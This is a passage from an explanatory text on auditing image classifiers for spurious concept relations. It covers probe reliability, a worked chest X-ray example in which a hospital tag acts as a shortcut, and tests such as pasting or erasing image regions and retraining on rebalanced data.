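Even when a concept is on the list, an audit may measure something else instead of that concept. *Probing the Probes* shows this for linear probes, the small classifiers that TCAV uses to find a concept's direction in a network.

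The researchers trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "car", using 50 images with cars and 50 without. They ran it on other images without cars and collected 50 false positives. They then trained a second probe, the false-positive probe, to separate these from ordinary images without cars. Its training data included no labelled cars, so it could learn only what the false positives had in common.

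Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the false-positive probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, while the cosine between the probes for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. The ordinary car probe seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, and some probes for "building" used the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

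Some of the overlap may come from the objects themselves rather than their surroundings, since the images mistaken for cars might include trucks, which also have wheels and shiny metal. Still, high accuracy does not prove that a probe has found its concept. In related work, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* how some networks trained to predict concepts still predict one after researchers mask the part of the image that shows it. Training probes with outlines of the object, or making them ignore position, generally brought them closer to the intended concept.

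The outputs of an attribute classifier have the same weakness, because they too are weighted sums of shared features, trained only to match labels. If the "male" output depends mostly on hair length, a strong relation between "wearing lipstick" and "male" may be a relation between lipstick and hair length. The network's accuracy on "male" would not reveal this.

### A tag that is not on the list

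Suppose a chest X-ray network predicts an enlarged heart, a broken rib and fluid around the lungs. Four of its units respond, in order, to the heart's outline, the base of the lungs, the ribs and a hospital tag. The weights for "enlarged heart" are (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), so the tag matters more than the heart, but nobody has labelled tags.

Suppose also that the mean cosine is 0 for unrelated pairs and 0.6 for positive pairs. Doctors expect an enlarged heart to be unrelated to a broken rib but positively related to fluid, since heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and fluid. Under Zhang and colleagues' thresholds, the result depends on which other output uses the tag.

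| Attribute compared with "enlarged heart" | Its weights | Cosine | Expected relation | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rib, not using the tag | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | Not related | No fault |
| Broken rib, using the tag | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | Not related | Failure mode |
| Fluid, using the tag | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | Positive | No fault |

The tag triggers a flag only if it links two listed attributes that people expect to be unrelated. In the last row, the network appears to have learned a sound medical relation, but the whole cosine comes from the tag. Even the correct flag identifies only hearts and ribs, so somebody still has to look at the images to find the tag.

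Blur is harder still because its effect can spread over many units, and the mask that Zhang and colleagues use favours concentrated cues. Suppose a cue adds 2 to a score and λ, the penalty for each unit kept, is 0.05. If one unit carries the cue, dropping it adds 4 to the error, and the mask keeps it. If 100 units contribute 0.02 each, dropping k of them changes the total to

(0.02k)² + 0.05(100 − k)

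which is lowest when k is about 62. The mask would discard more than half of the cue before the audit compared any attributes.

### Confirming a flagged relation

A flag is a reason to test the network further. The easiest test is usually to measure accuracy on the rare combination, as Zhang and colleagues did to check their failure modes. In the X-ray example, that means patients with a broken rib and a normal heart. A large drop in accuracy means the network does worse on these patients, but not necessarily because of the tag, since they might also be older or have been scanned lying down.

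Accuracy estimates for rare combinations are also noisy. With 20 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that scarce minority images made model selection on validation data unreliable. Good accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since relying on a tag can do no visible harm until the network moves to a hospital that uses different tags.

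Editing the image tests the suspected feature directly. An auditor can paste the tag onto images that lack it and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish that a model relied on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* added a patch to training pictures of dogs, then pasted it onto pictures of ships. As more of the training dogs carried the patch, the network misclassified more of the patched ships and recognised fewer dogs without the patch.

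An edit can have side effects, so the auditor should also paste in a meaningless mark of the same size. If predictions switch just as often, the tag's content is not the cause. Erasing the tag is a useful second check, but if predictions stay the same, the network may also rely on another cue for the same hospital, such as the scanner's contrast.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, automate this kind of edit. A vision-language model finds the patches of an image that match a phrase, and the method hides them and records how far the prediction changes. On CelebA, its ranking of concepts correlated at 0.42 to 0.62 with a ranking based on hand-drawn outlines, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the reference ranking also came from hiding regions. Hiding the mouth removes both lipstick and a smile, so the method can't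 separate their effects. It also can't test lighting, because there is no region to hide.

To test whether imbalanced data caused the reliance, the auditor selects images so that the tag is equally common with and without an enlarged heart, retrains the classifier, and repeats the audit. If the relation weakens, the imbalance probably caused it, but if it persists, as the overlap between blond hair and "male" did for Serianni and colleagues, the cause is probably something else.

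The retrained network provides only indirect evidence about the original because it is a different network. It should have the same number of training images as the original, and one run of each is not enough. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, as it did in the most skewed Waterbirds networks, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 14 points. Averaging five runs of each network reduces that to about 6.

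Rebalancing also requires a label for the tag on every image used. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels automatically by clustering heat maps, but the clustering worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. The most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared needs no group labels and instead adds counterfactual images to the training set.
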